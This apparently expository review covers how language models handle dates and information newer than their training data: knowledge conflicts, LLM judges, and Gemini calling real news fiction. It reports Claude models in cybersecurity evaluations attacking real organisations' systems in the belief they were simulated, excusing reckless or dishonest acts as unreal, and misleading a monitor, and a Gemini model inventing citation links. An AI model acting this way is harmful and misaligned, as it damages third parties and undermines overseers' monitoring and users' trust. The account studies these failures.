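The 94.6% figure comes from a model that the researchers had fine-tuned with a year in its system prompt. Without that fine-tuning, the stated year matched in 50.7% of cases and the associative year in 1.4%. The weight edits aimed at verb tense brought the associative year to within six years of the target in all eight models, but the models still stated 2022 or 2023.

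The 1.7% match rate makes the problem look worse than it is for dates that users are likely to need. The targets ran from 1900 to 2250, but the associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could match only 12 of the 351 targets. It matched six of those 12. The model may have implied some of these six years even without a prompt. But when the prompt gave 2029, six years after the cutoff, the associative year was also 2029.

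The researchers repeated the prompting test on nine newer models, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. Qwen3.5-9B stated the target year every time, but its associative year matched in only 1.1% of cases. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also stated it every time and reached 53.3% on verb tense, the highest of any model. But larger models did not consistently do better. Gemma 3 27B did worse on both measures than Gemma 3 12B.

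The two years also depend on different processes inside the model. In OLMo 2 7B, the researchers found that a single direction in the model's internal activity, at the position of the year in the prompt, controls the tense. When they replaced its value with the value from a prompt about a different year, the verb usually changed to suit that year. They found no comparable mechanism for the stated year, because the parts of the model that affected the answer varied with the wording of the question.

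A model could therefore plausibly tell the programmer, correctly, that it is September 2026 and still process "August 2026" in her release note as a future date. That would help explain why telling a model the date does not always correct how it handles dates, as when Gemini 3 rejected the year a user gave it.

The experiments do not establish this, because the researchers did not measure false rejection. They never gave a model a true document from after its cutoff and asked whether it was genuine, so it is unknown whether the associative year affects that judgement. All the models they tested are open, and the largest has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

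Another of their tests also counts against a simple link between verb tense and disbelief. They replaced the year with a named event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games took place in 2026, more than two years after the OLMo 2 models' data ended, but the models still favoured the past tense. A model that uses the future tense when given a year may therefore not do so when the text names an event from that year instead.

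## What happens when the prompt contradicts what the model learned

Even when a model has the date right, the 5.0 in the release note conflicts with the 4.2 it learned in training. Early studies of such knowledge conflicts seemed to disagree. Some found that models stick to what they learned in training, while others found that models accept almost anything they read.

### Stubborn models and persuadable ones

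In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model could answer correctly from a passage, then created a conflict by replacing every mention of the answer with another name, date or number of the same type. One altered passage stated that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

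The researchers measured this tendency with the memorization ratio:

*M* = *p*(original) / (*p*(original) + *p*(substitute))

Here *p*(original) is the share of questions on which the model keeps the old answer, and *p*(substitute) is the share on which it gives the new one. The ratio leaves out the many replies that match neither. For example, when an altered passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", one model translated the name as "the oiled bird".

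The main model was T5, small by today's standards, which the researchers trained to answer questions from a retrieved passage. It kept the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on a general set of questions, and up to 75% of the time after training on news questions. This happened mainly with answers that had appeared in its training examples. On new questions, the memorization ratio was 27.1% for those answers and 1.5% for the rest.

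Larger versions relied more on memory. The ratio for practised answers rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Training on poor passages had a similar effect, because a model that often receives irrelevant text learns to answer without it. Models relied much less on memory when they received several retrieved passages instead of one. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found memorization of only 2% to 15%, even with the answer altered in every passage.

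Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swapped passages were unconvincing. For example, when London replaces Washington in a sentence about the US capital, the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument. ChatGPT was given such a sentence and still answered Washington.

They therefore had ChatGPT write a whole new passage for each rival answer. They first asked eight models questions without a passage and recorded each model's answer and the background it gave. If a model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, ChatGPT would write a passage saying Jeff Dean held the post. A separate program checked that each passage supported the rival answer. The researchers dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since its stored answer was evidently not firm. For GPT-4,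 this left 9,544 questions about people, places and works, and 1,356 yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning.

The models mostly kept their stored answers when given the swapped passages, as in the earlier work. They readily adopted the rival answer when a coherent passage supporting it was the only evidence. But when they saw a passage for each answer, they tended to choose the one that agreed with their stored knowledge. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) also reports that models "almost inevitably" give the context's answer when coherent text supports it.

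*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found that the more confident a model is in its stored answer, and the stranger the new answer looks, the less often the model adopts the new one. This explains much of the apparent disagreement. A garbled sentence about a famous capital sets a strange alternative against a firm stored answer, while a fluent passage about an obscure film producer sets a plausible alternative against a weak one.

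*Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that when the context conflicts with a model's stored knowledge, the model relies more on that knowledge as the context gets longer. So the programmer might get a different reply if she pasted the entire Harrow manual instead of a one-page note.

Newer models still accept most plausible errors. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Their own test used 86 professional-level questions in health, psychology and economics that every model could answer reliably without help. Each model then read an encyclopedia-style article supporting a wrong answer, and in most cases it adopted that answer. The exception was an older set of overtly false claims, which the models accepted least often.

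Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned. Those responses usually kept the model's own answer, which was correct because every document was false. The same behavior would lead the model to reject true information if the document were true and the model's training were out of date.

These results suggest that most models would accept the note about Harrow 5.0, since version 5.0 is an ordinary successor to 4.2. Models are more likely to reject a true claim when it looks strange, as news of a sudden war or the capture of a president often does. An ordinary claim can also look strange to a model that is wrong about the date.

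### One model can err in both directions

Most of these experiments asked models to answer from a passage. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and changed the task to test whether the outcome depends on what the user wants done with the passage. They tested five open models from the Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, and added GPT-5.2 in a later revision.

To find out what a model believed, Sun and colleagues used questions with at least two defensible answers. They asked the model whether each answer was correct, yes or no, in several different wordings. An answer counted as the model's belief only if the model accepted it every time and rejected its rival. Asking repeatedly guards against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user suggests, though they concede that it does not remove the problem. The filter left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2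 but only 177 for OLMo2-7B.

Each question came with a passage that supported the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. The plausible contradictions were existing passages that supported the rival answer. GPT-4o created the implausible ones by rewriting the text to break common sense or logic. For example, if a model answers that a boulder from an asteroid made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction attributes them to the pull of Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party.

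The models then worked on five tasks:

| Task | What the model receives | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One passage | The sentence that answers the question, word for word |
| Passage only | One passage and an instruction to use nothing else | The passage's answer |
| Stored knowledge only | One passage and an instruction to ignore it | The model's own answer |
| Combining | One contradicting passage and an instruction to use it together with stored knowledge | Both answers |
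| Two passages | One passage on each side | Both answers |

The models copied implausible sentences about as well as ordinary ones, and some copied them slightly better. A model can therefore reproduce a claim that it would dispute in another task. If the programmer asked only for the sentence in the release note that gives the version number, she would probably get it.

In the passage-only task, models made errors by relying on what they had learned instead of the passage. GPT-5.2 was told to use only the passage, but it scored about 31 percentage points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what it had learned than when the two matched. Sun and colleagues call this the largest drop of any model, but their detailed results show larger drops for both Qwen models.

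The stored-knowledge task produced the opposite error. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one. It had orders to ignore the passage in every case, yet a plausible text cost it more than 55 points. The Qwen models show the same reversal:

| Model and task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
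|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, passage only | 78.8% | 47.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, passage only | 87.4% | 70.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, stored knowledge only | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, stored knowledge only | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.2, stored knowledge only | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |

The same model thus relies too much on what it learned in one task and too much on the prompt in another. Calling a model "stubborn" without naming the task is misleading, and a high rate of agreement with documents doesn't prove that the model won't reject a true one.

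The combining task comes closest to what the programmer needs. Ideally, the model would tell her that its training data lists 4.2 as the latest version and that her note announces 5.0. The equivalent in this task is choosing exactly the two expected answers, which the open models did in at most 2.1% of cases when the contradiction was plausible. The prompt instructed them to list every correct choice but didn't specify that there would be two, so part of this failure may reflect a habit of picking one option in a multiple-choice test.

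When the prompt contained two passages, all six models did better if the contradicting passage was implausible. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 with an implausible contradicting passage and 59.7 with a plausible one, on a measure that gives partial credit for finding one of the answers. This does not fit well with the idea that models simply trust whatever sounds most credible. An implausible passage may make the disagreement easier to notice, but the experiment did not establish the reason.

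Models followed a passage more when it included an explanation supporting its answer. Adding one to a plausible passage raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the passage-only task from 70.2% to 85.5%, but lowered its score on the stored-knowledge task from 25.7% to 4.1%. Repeating the same passage improved the passage-only score about as much and reduced the stored-knowledge score less. Stricter instructions did not reliably help. Telling models that they "MUST" use only the specified source raised Mistral-7B's average score slightly but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 44.5 to 30.8.

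The conflict also affects models that grade other models' answers. A grader may penalise an answer that matches the reference but contradicts what the grader learned.

### How the two answers compete

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, components that move information from earlier words to the position where the model is about to write the next one. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, identified some heads that mainly carry information from the context and others that mainly carry stored knowledge. In simplified form, the competition over Harrow's latest version would run as follows:

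1. The context heads carry "5.0" from the release note to the position where the answer will go.
2. The memory heads respond to the name "Harrow" and bring up "4.2", which training has linked to it.
3. Each contribution raises the probability of its own answer.
4. The model usually writes the answer that ends up with the higher probability.

Jin and colleagues proposed resolving conflicts by switching off or altering particular heads, which would make sense only if those heads influence the outcome. But the roles are less clearly divided than the list implies. Luo and colleagues describe the research on these mechanisms as mixed and conclude that the balance between context and memory depends on the setting.

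In this account, no step has to determine which answer is more recent. The model can output an old version number because training linked it very strongly to the name, even if the note carries a clear date. Dates may influence the heads, but the competition does not guarantee it.

A model can also detect that a statement is false without disputing it in its output. Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of this inside Qwen3-8B with a Jacobian lens, which shows which words the activity in a model's middle layers makes more likely. They put an invented fact in the system prompt and counted how often words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output.

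In the original model, these words surfaced well above the level for an empty prompt. The researchers ran this test on answers written by a retrained model, because the original model usually did not treat the false fact as true. The results were similar when the model was only reading the prompt. The model thus represented the conflict internally and not only in its replies.

This readout shows what the model treats as false, which may be true. A true statement that strongly contradicts old training data could plausibly produce the same words as a false one. The readout would then suggest that the model had detected an error, when it was about to reject a true statement.

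Sutradhar and Roger had retrained the model to treat facts from its prompt as its own knowledge, but when the invented facts were dated after its cutoff, it tended to credit the prompt instead. They attribute this to the model knowing nothing about the events beforehand. Although this was a failure for their purpose, it would be close to ideal for the programmer, because "according to your release note, version 5.0 is out" reports the claim and its source without denying it.

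Some models notice a conflict but don't tell the user about it. Luo and colleagues found that Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning traces than in the explanations they gave users, while Claude mentioned it more often in its explanations. A user who sees only the final reply may therefore not know that the model doubted the document or deliberately overrode it.

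### How training sets the balance

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied what determines whether a model relies on its prompt or on what it learned in training. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of 50,000 people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university and a field of study. They left another 50,000 people out of training to test whether a model could use information in the prompt about someone new.

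Researchers first trained a model on documents that stated each fact once. It memorised the facts but never learned to take an answer from the context, because the documents never contained an earlier statement to copy. They then trained another model on documents with two differently worded paragraphs about each person. This model had to recall the facts to predict the first paragraph, but could copy them from there to predict the second. It learned both skills, but when the context contradicted what it had memorised, it always followed the context, even for people whose facts it had memorised well.

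The result changed when the researchers replaced 1% of the facts in the first paragraphs with random values and left the later paragraphs correct. Early in training, the model still followed the context, but as its memory improved, it increasingly gave its stored answers instead.

If the earlier paragraph is wrong once in every 100 cases, copying from it is right at most 99% of the time. Once the model recalls a person's birthplace correctly 99.5% of the time, memory is more accurate than copying, so training rewards the model for using memory. The 99.5% figure is illustrative, but Kim and colleagues explain the shift in the same way.

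By the end of training, the model relied so heavily on memory that it answered only 31.5% of questions about new people correctly, even though the answers were in the context. Its attention had shifted from the facts in the text to the person's name, although it had no stored facts about that person to recall. A release note about an unknown product would be of little use to such a model.

The model mostly kept its ability to use the context when some people appeared far more often than others, as they do in real text. The most common person appeared about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. With the same 1% of errors, accuracy on new people was 84.0%. The model never saw enough of the rare people to memorise them well, so it still had to use the context. When the context contradicted its memory, it tended to answer from memory for the most common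 5% of people and from the context for the rarest 5%.

This reproduces the pattern in *ClashEval*, where a model's confidence in its stored answer affects whether it accepts a conflicting answer from the prompt. It also suggests that a subject's fame can make a model less likely to accept a true update about it. A model that has seen "Harrow 4.2" on thousands of pages should be less likely to accept that version 5.0 exists than to accept a new version of an obscure tool.

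Kim and colleagues found a similar development in real models. They examined copies of Pythia, a family of open models, saved at different points in pretraining. The models first favoured the context and later their stored knowledge. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, ended up almost always giving its stored answer, which agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding on model size. This evidence from Pythia is only correlational, however, because nobody varied the training data to test the cause.

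Instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model practises following instructions, reversed the preference:

| Model | Stored answer, before | Stored answer, after | Context's answer, before | Context's answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 87% | 18% | 5% | 78% |
| Olmo-7B | 55% | 21% | 39% | 72% |

Many instruction examples ask a model to summarise or answer from a supplied text that is nearly always right. A model fresh from pretraining and a chatbot built on it can therefore behave in opposite ways, which is another reason for the early disagreement between studies. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) describes a related effect during training, in which useful context shifts learning away from storing facts and towards reading them from the text.

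Training can also have the opposite effect. When Kim and colleagues took a small model that had learned to rely on its context and trained it further on texts with errors, it began to favour its stored answers, especially those in which it had high confidence. More errors produced a stronger shift. Training a chatbot to resist misinformation using many false documents and few true but surprising ones could therefore make it reject true information more often. This is an inference from small models and invented biographies, and nobody has shown that it explains the behaviour of a commercial chatbot.

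### What false passages cannot show about true ones

Most of this research inserts false statements into the prompt, which limits its use for understanding false rejection. The model that answered "Germany" despite the passage about Taiwan may not have followed the prompt, but its answer was correct. The resistance rate from such an experiment doesn't distinguish between a model that rejects a statement because it is false and one that would keep its learned answer whatever the evidence.

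False passages can also contain clues that true ones lack. Swapped names leave traces of the original text, and a made-up passage about a well-known fact conflicts with the other things the model learned about the subject. A true update usually fits with them, so models may accept it more readily. For example, Harrow 5.0 has the same makers as 4.2 and runs on the same computers, and only the version number and some features are new.

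The usual tests also record only which answer a model chose, not its comments on the text. A model that answers "4.2" may have overlooked the note, misread the question, or rejected the note as a forgery. All three count the same in the memorization ratio, although only the last involves the accusation that users complain about.

Even some of the older data include true corrections. Xie and colleagues kept questions that models had answered wrongly, and GPT-4 was wrong on 48.7% of the questions about people, places and works. In one example, the model's stored answer for the producer of the film *The Cardinal* was Martin Ransohoff, and the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger. Sticking with Ransohoff would be a false rejection, while sticking with Washington as the US capital would not, but an overall score doesn't separate the two cases.

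Lai and Huang's test with true passages about events after the model's training cutoff gives a more direct measure. But a new event often contradicts nothing the model learned, so their results may not apply to facts that replace older ones, such as version numbers or office-holders.

*DYNAMICQA* (2024) compares changing facts with disputed facts and with facts that have stayed the same. A model may have learned several versions of a changing fact. The test measures how far a passage in the prompt shifts the probabilities of the model's possible answers.

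*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote paper on this work, reports that a fact's tendency to change was the most consistent sign that a passage would fail to persuade a model, and a better one than the fact's popularity. One might expect the opposite, because a model that has stored several versions of a fact should be unsure of it. If the finding holds for current chatbots, they are least likely to accept new information on the subjects where they most often need it. The finding also complicates the account of Kim and colleagues, in which models follow the context when their own knowledge is weak. Their experiment did not include facts that change, since each invented person had only one true birthplace.

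Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested models on real documents that contradicted their wrong answers. According to Sun and colleagues, the models corrected themselves more reliably than experiments with artificial passages had suggested. But if a model's old answer appeared anywhere in the document, the model was more likely to keep it. Real announcements often mention what they replace. A release note for Harrow 5.0 would probably explain how to upgrade from 4.2, which would show the model its outdated answer again.

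## Why models take real events for fiction, forgery or a test

A model that sticks to its old answer can ignore the new material. If it disputes it instead, it has to explain where the material came from, since someone must have written the article or taken the photograph. Models have dismissed genuine material as forgery, fiction, forecasts and test questions.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. By his account, the model would not accept that it was 2025 and kept arguing that he was tricking it. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it accused him of making them with generative AI. It also claimed that genuine Wikipedia entries were AI-generated and listed the "dead giveaways". When he gave it results from Google's image search, it pointed to tiny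 details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery.

Karpathy then realised he had not switched on the search tool. Once he did, the model searched the web and accepted the date. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model also apologised and that its pretraining data ran only through 2024. Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, so the released product may have behaved differently. This is also only one conversation, although Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) mentions other users who had similar arguments with chatbots, for example about who held political office.

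The material was genuine, so the "giveaways" could not have been signs of forgery. The model had apparently already rejected the date and then produced details to support that rejection.

More evidence from Karpathy would hardly have helped. Suppose a model puts the odds that it is 2025 at 1 to 10,000, and assumes that if it is not, the user is a prankster with an even chance of forging a convincing article. One article doubles the odds, to 2 to 10,000. A second adds almost nothing, because a prankster who can forge one can forge another. Search results are harder to dismiss as forgeries, because the model chooses the queries and the user does not supply the pages.

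Gemini 2.5, the previous version, made similar errors. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user shared a picture from a security camera, and the model wrongly rejected the picture's year. When the user played along and claimed to be from the future, the model accepted this false claim and replied that it was still April 2024 and that the user was somehow sending it information from 2025. Another user found that Gemini 2.5 gave the right date in Google's chatbot but gave the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. A third explained that the chatbot has tools for looking up the date.

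A model can state the right date and still treat past events as future ones. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, a user posted the model's review of a long document. The model gave the current date as 3 April 2025, then criticised the document for describing supposedly future events as past. Its examples included fires in southern California in January 2025 and web pages the writer had consulted on 1 April, all before the date the model had given. This looks like the split between the year a model states and its internal sense of the year, although one excerpt cannot confirm the cause.

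### Reasoning traces that treat the news as fiction

Google shows users a summary of Gemini's reasoning trace, and some users have published what they saw. In November 2025, the writer of a non-fiction newsletter about AI asked Gemini 3 to edit her text. Although the system prompt gave the correct date, the model treated the text in its trace as "a purely fictional scenario" to be edited for flow, clarity and internal consistency. It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as part of an "imagined future". Nothing in the edits it returned showed that it had made these assumptions.

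Those edits may have been good, but an editor who takes a text for fiction checks it for consistency rather than accuracy. If the newsletter had given a wrong figure for GPT-5, the model would have had little reason to object. In a case like this, the user never sees a denial, and the only symptom is an error that the model leaves uncorrected.

Another user published traces in February 2026, this time with search switched on. Asked who leads the Department of War, as the US government had renamed the Defense Department the previous September, the model correctly answered Pete Hegseth. But in the trace it suspected that the news pages, dated 2026, came from an "alternate reality or satire". Asked which language models were the most advanced, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative. It took reports about the vice president hosting a talk show from the White House for simulated search results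 and suspected a test of how it handled such material, then decided to answer from them as if they were real.

This user found the answers nearly always reasonable, though the model spent extra time and text building hypothetical scenarios. In response to a question about the most surprising events of 2026 so far, the model considered presenting a "future forecast", including scheduled events, as "current news". Such an answer could report something that never happened.

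In one case, the same confusion may have led a model to make things up. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* describes a user who was converting a website with Antigravity, Google's coding tool, when the model offered to add references for statements about a war. The model invented the links, so they did not work. It then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. Google's ordinary chatbot gave the same user several good, current links. The model gave its explanation afterwards, and the confusion about the date may not be why it invented the links, since models also invent links about subjects they know well.

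The published traces show that a model can write that the news is fictional and still answer correctly. They can't show how common this is, because users post the strange cases. They also come from a single family of models. A summarized trace may leave out steps or make a passing thought look like a firm conclusion, and even a full trace is an imperfect record of what produced the answer. For example, a model that writes "I will treat this as fiction" may only be finding a way to carry on with the task.

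The newsletter writer also asked Gemini 3 how likely it was that its environment was simulated, and it often answered more than 99%. During a casual coding task, its estimate of the chance that it was being tested ranged from 10% to 65%. These figures are weaker evidence than the traces, because asking the question introduces the idea. When Anthropic later asked its own models similar questions, the wording affected the answers.

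### Real systems taken for a simulation

In 2026, several Claude models treated real computer systems as parts of an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases, which occurred while the company was testing how well the models could break into computers. Each model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models gained access to the systems of real organisations.

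Claude Mythos 5 at first reasoned correctly that on the real internet its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation after all, because it did not recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' security certificates and because the systems gave the year as 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. The model had treated its own lack of knowledge about the issuers as evidence that the certificates were fake, and 2026 would seem wrong only to a model that placed the present too early.

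Unlike Karpathy's Gemini, this model had a prompt that described its surroundings as invented. It therefore made both errors, accepting that false description and rejecting the true evidence against it. A model that gave less weight to its prompt might have done better here, but it might also be less likely to accept a genuine release note for Harrow 5.0.

In July, Anthropic concluded from what the models wrote about themselves that they had believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew that claim in September, after testing whether the models' stated beliefs fitted the evidence, and now describes their reasoning as biased towards finishing the task.

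Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the task on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of it real, but during the task the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only about 1% of its steps. The gap was smaller for an unreleased research model that had examined the question at length: 66% in isolation and 31% during the task. Part of both gaps may come from asking directly, since nobody asked the models this question during the task.

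The models could often recognise the evidence, but earlier events in the session changed how they interpreted it. Researchers interrupted Mythos 5's transcript at different points and asked the model about real-world effects. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, the model acknowledged them in up to 88% of replies. Later in the task, this fell to about 15% and then almost to zero. Something similar may have happened when Karpathy showed a model more articles after it had already called the earlier ones fake.

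It is less clear that believing in a simulation caused the harmful behaviour. The researchers took the transcript from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, added signs that the systems were real, and let the model continue. The share of continuations that acknowledged the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took unauthorised steps in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when the researchers inserted text explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of cases. This model's talk of simulation may have been partly a justification for continuing.

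The research model's behaviour depended more on whether it took the situation to be real. In the original run, it had recognised a real company and stopped. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the situation was simulated.

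A model can still cause harm after recognising that its target is real. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

The mistake can also spread to a model that checks another model's work. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's steps when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when the researchers removed the reasoning. Repeated claims in the reasoning that everything was simulated had led the monitor to make the same mistake.

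### Later dates appear mostly in forecasts and fiction

One explanation for Gemini's behaviour is that no model's training data contains genuine reports from after the data ends. If the data ends in January 2025, any text in it set in November 2025 is a forecast, a plan, a story or a mistake, even though genuine reports from that month will eventually outnumber all of these. When a prompt implies that it is November 2025, the model therefore continues it as the kind of text that had such dates in its training data.

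In the published traces, the model often gives the date as its reason for doubt, which fits this account. The pattern also appears outside Gemini. In one of Anthropic's later test scenarios, the stated date was August 2026, but a Claude model assumed it was 2025 and argued that certificates from the real internet would carry that year.

But if every model has this gap, the gap alone can't explain why models behave so differently. In a fourth incident, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 treated outside systems as part of its exercise but never called its surroundings simulated. The small models that van Adrichem and colleagues studied used the past tense for the 2026 Winter Olympics, which took place after their training data ended. The gap also explains why models take real events for fiction better than it explains why they take them for a test, since few forecasts or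 novels are about somebody examining a language model.

Researchers could test this explanation directly and fairly easily by giving a model the same true report with its real date, with an earlier date and with no date, then counting how often the trace calls it fictional. Without such a comparison, the explanation is a plausible conjecture.

### Practice on invented tasks

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. Many of these tasks use mock websites or made-up situations, so a model with a lot of this practice might take any odd fact as a sign of another exercise. The newsletter writer suspected this of Gemini 3 and guessed that Google had left the habit in place because it raised the model's test scores.

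Some users saw support for this in Gemini 3's ability to reproduce the canary string of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. A canary string is a unique code that test makers add to their files so that developers can exclude those files from training data. But the string also appears on web pages that only discuss it, and Google reportedly filters its training data by looking for the contents of the tests rather than the string. A model could therefore learn the string without being trained on the tests.

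Anthropic's review of its own training provides better evidence. The company suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure, because so many of their training environments are simulated. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. It was right about the setting, since the websites and applications were mock-ups.

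In the type of computer task where this excuse was concentrated, the rate fell from about 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. If training had rewarded the excuse, the rate would probably have risen. The company did not find a definitive root cause.

In an experiment that came close to a controlled test, researchers trained another version of Mythos 5 from a copy saved midway through reinforcement learning, this time with more exercises in appropriate conduct. An exercise might, for example, set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. A grading model then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra exercises about 2.8.

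Those extra exercises were also invented, so adding invented tasks does not necessarily make a model's reasoning worse. What the tasks reward seems to matter more. But the scores cover every kind of convenient reasoning, including bending a rule, not just mistaking something real for a simulation.

### Training against deception

Developers also train models to question false premises and to resist flattery, misinformation and instructions that attackers hide in web pages or documents. Attackers often try to make a model believe something strange about its situation, so one user wondered whether training against such attacks had made Gemini suspicious of any surprising claim. If so, a true statement about the date could look like the start of a trick, and Gemini 3 did treat Karpathy's statement that way.

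Experiments by Kim and colleagues give this explanation some support, because small models relied more on their stored answers after further training on texts with errors. But a generally suspicious model should not accept a visitor from the future, as Gemini 2.5 did, and one detailed review described Gemini 3 as quick to flatter users and reverse itself. This explanation has the least direct evidence of those proposed for Gemini's behaviour, because nobody outside Google can compare versions of the model with and without the training in question.

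A tendency to guess rather than decline to answer may also contribute. When Gemini 3 Pro did not answer correctly on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time and declined to answer the rest of the time. GPT-5.1 at a high reasoning setting gave a wrong answer in 51% of such cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 26%. A model that rarely replies "I can't tell" must usually either accept a claim or deny it. That would help explain why Gemini 3 flatly denied claims instead of expressing doubt, but not why it denied them instead of accepting them.

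### Results from newer models

The dated Gemini cases involve versions 2.5 and 3, so they are not evidence about later releases. For Claude, Anthropic gave nine models transcripts of the original incidents, cut off at the key decisions, and asked whether the systems were real. On the transcripts from Mythos 5 and the research model, Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real in about 65% and 79% of its replies, respectively, more than any other model. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so in at most about 22%. Answering a question about another model's transcript is easier than noticing the problem unprompted during a task.

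The company also rebuilt the exercise with simulated systems and let each model work through it from the start. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only in runs where they had described the environment as a simulation. They were right, so the test doesn't show how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation.

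## Grading answers against a reference the model disagrees with

Developers often use LLMs to grade other models' answers. The LLM judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returns a verdict, usually "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". A program that only compared strings would reject correct answers that were worded differently from the reference. For example, if the reference is "5.0", the judge should accept "The latest release of Harrow is version 5".

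Grading answers with an LLM judge usually works well. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human annotator agreed with the judge on 98% to 100% of sampled answers, depending on the type of question. But a judge whose training data ends in January 2026 might mark the answer about Harrow wrong, because the latest version it learned about was 4.2.

Such errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions about facts that have recently changed. Model A gives 80 current answers and 20 outdated ones, while Model B gives 40 and 60. A judge that follows the references scores them 80 and 40. A judge that relies entirely on its own outdated knowledge scores them 20 and 60, so the less accurate model wins. Using the second judge's verdicts as training rewards would reinforce outdated answers.

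### Swapping the reference

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges would follow a reference that contradicted what they had learned. It used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about named people and things) and SciQ (science exam questions). Another 452 came from FreshQA, whose maintainers update the answers as facts change.

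The researchers replaced each reference with a wrong answer in two ways. For a random swap, they took another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person or number. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. GPT-4o then wrote one candidate answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped reference. Each judge graded both candidates against both references.

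A verdict counted as accurate if it followed the reference, even when the reference was false. The researchers measured how much accuracy fell after the swap:

gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference

These are some of the results for random swaps on SciQ:

| Judge | Original reference | Swapped reference | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 |
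| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 |

For most judges, the gaps were largest on SciQ, perhaps because models learn basic science firmly. Plausible swaps caused smaller gaps, such as 22.0 points for GPT-4o on SciQ. Larger models were not consistently better at following the reference. With random swaps on NQ-Open, Qwen-2.5-32B had a gap of 30.4 points, compared with 23.7 for the 7B version.

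### One question, four pairings

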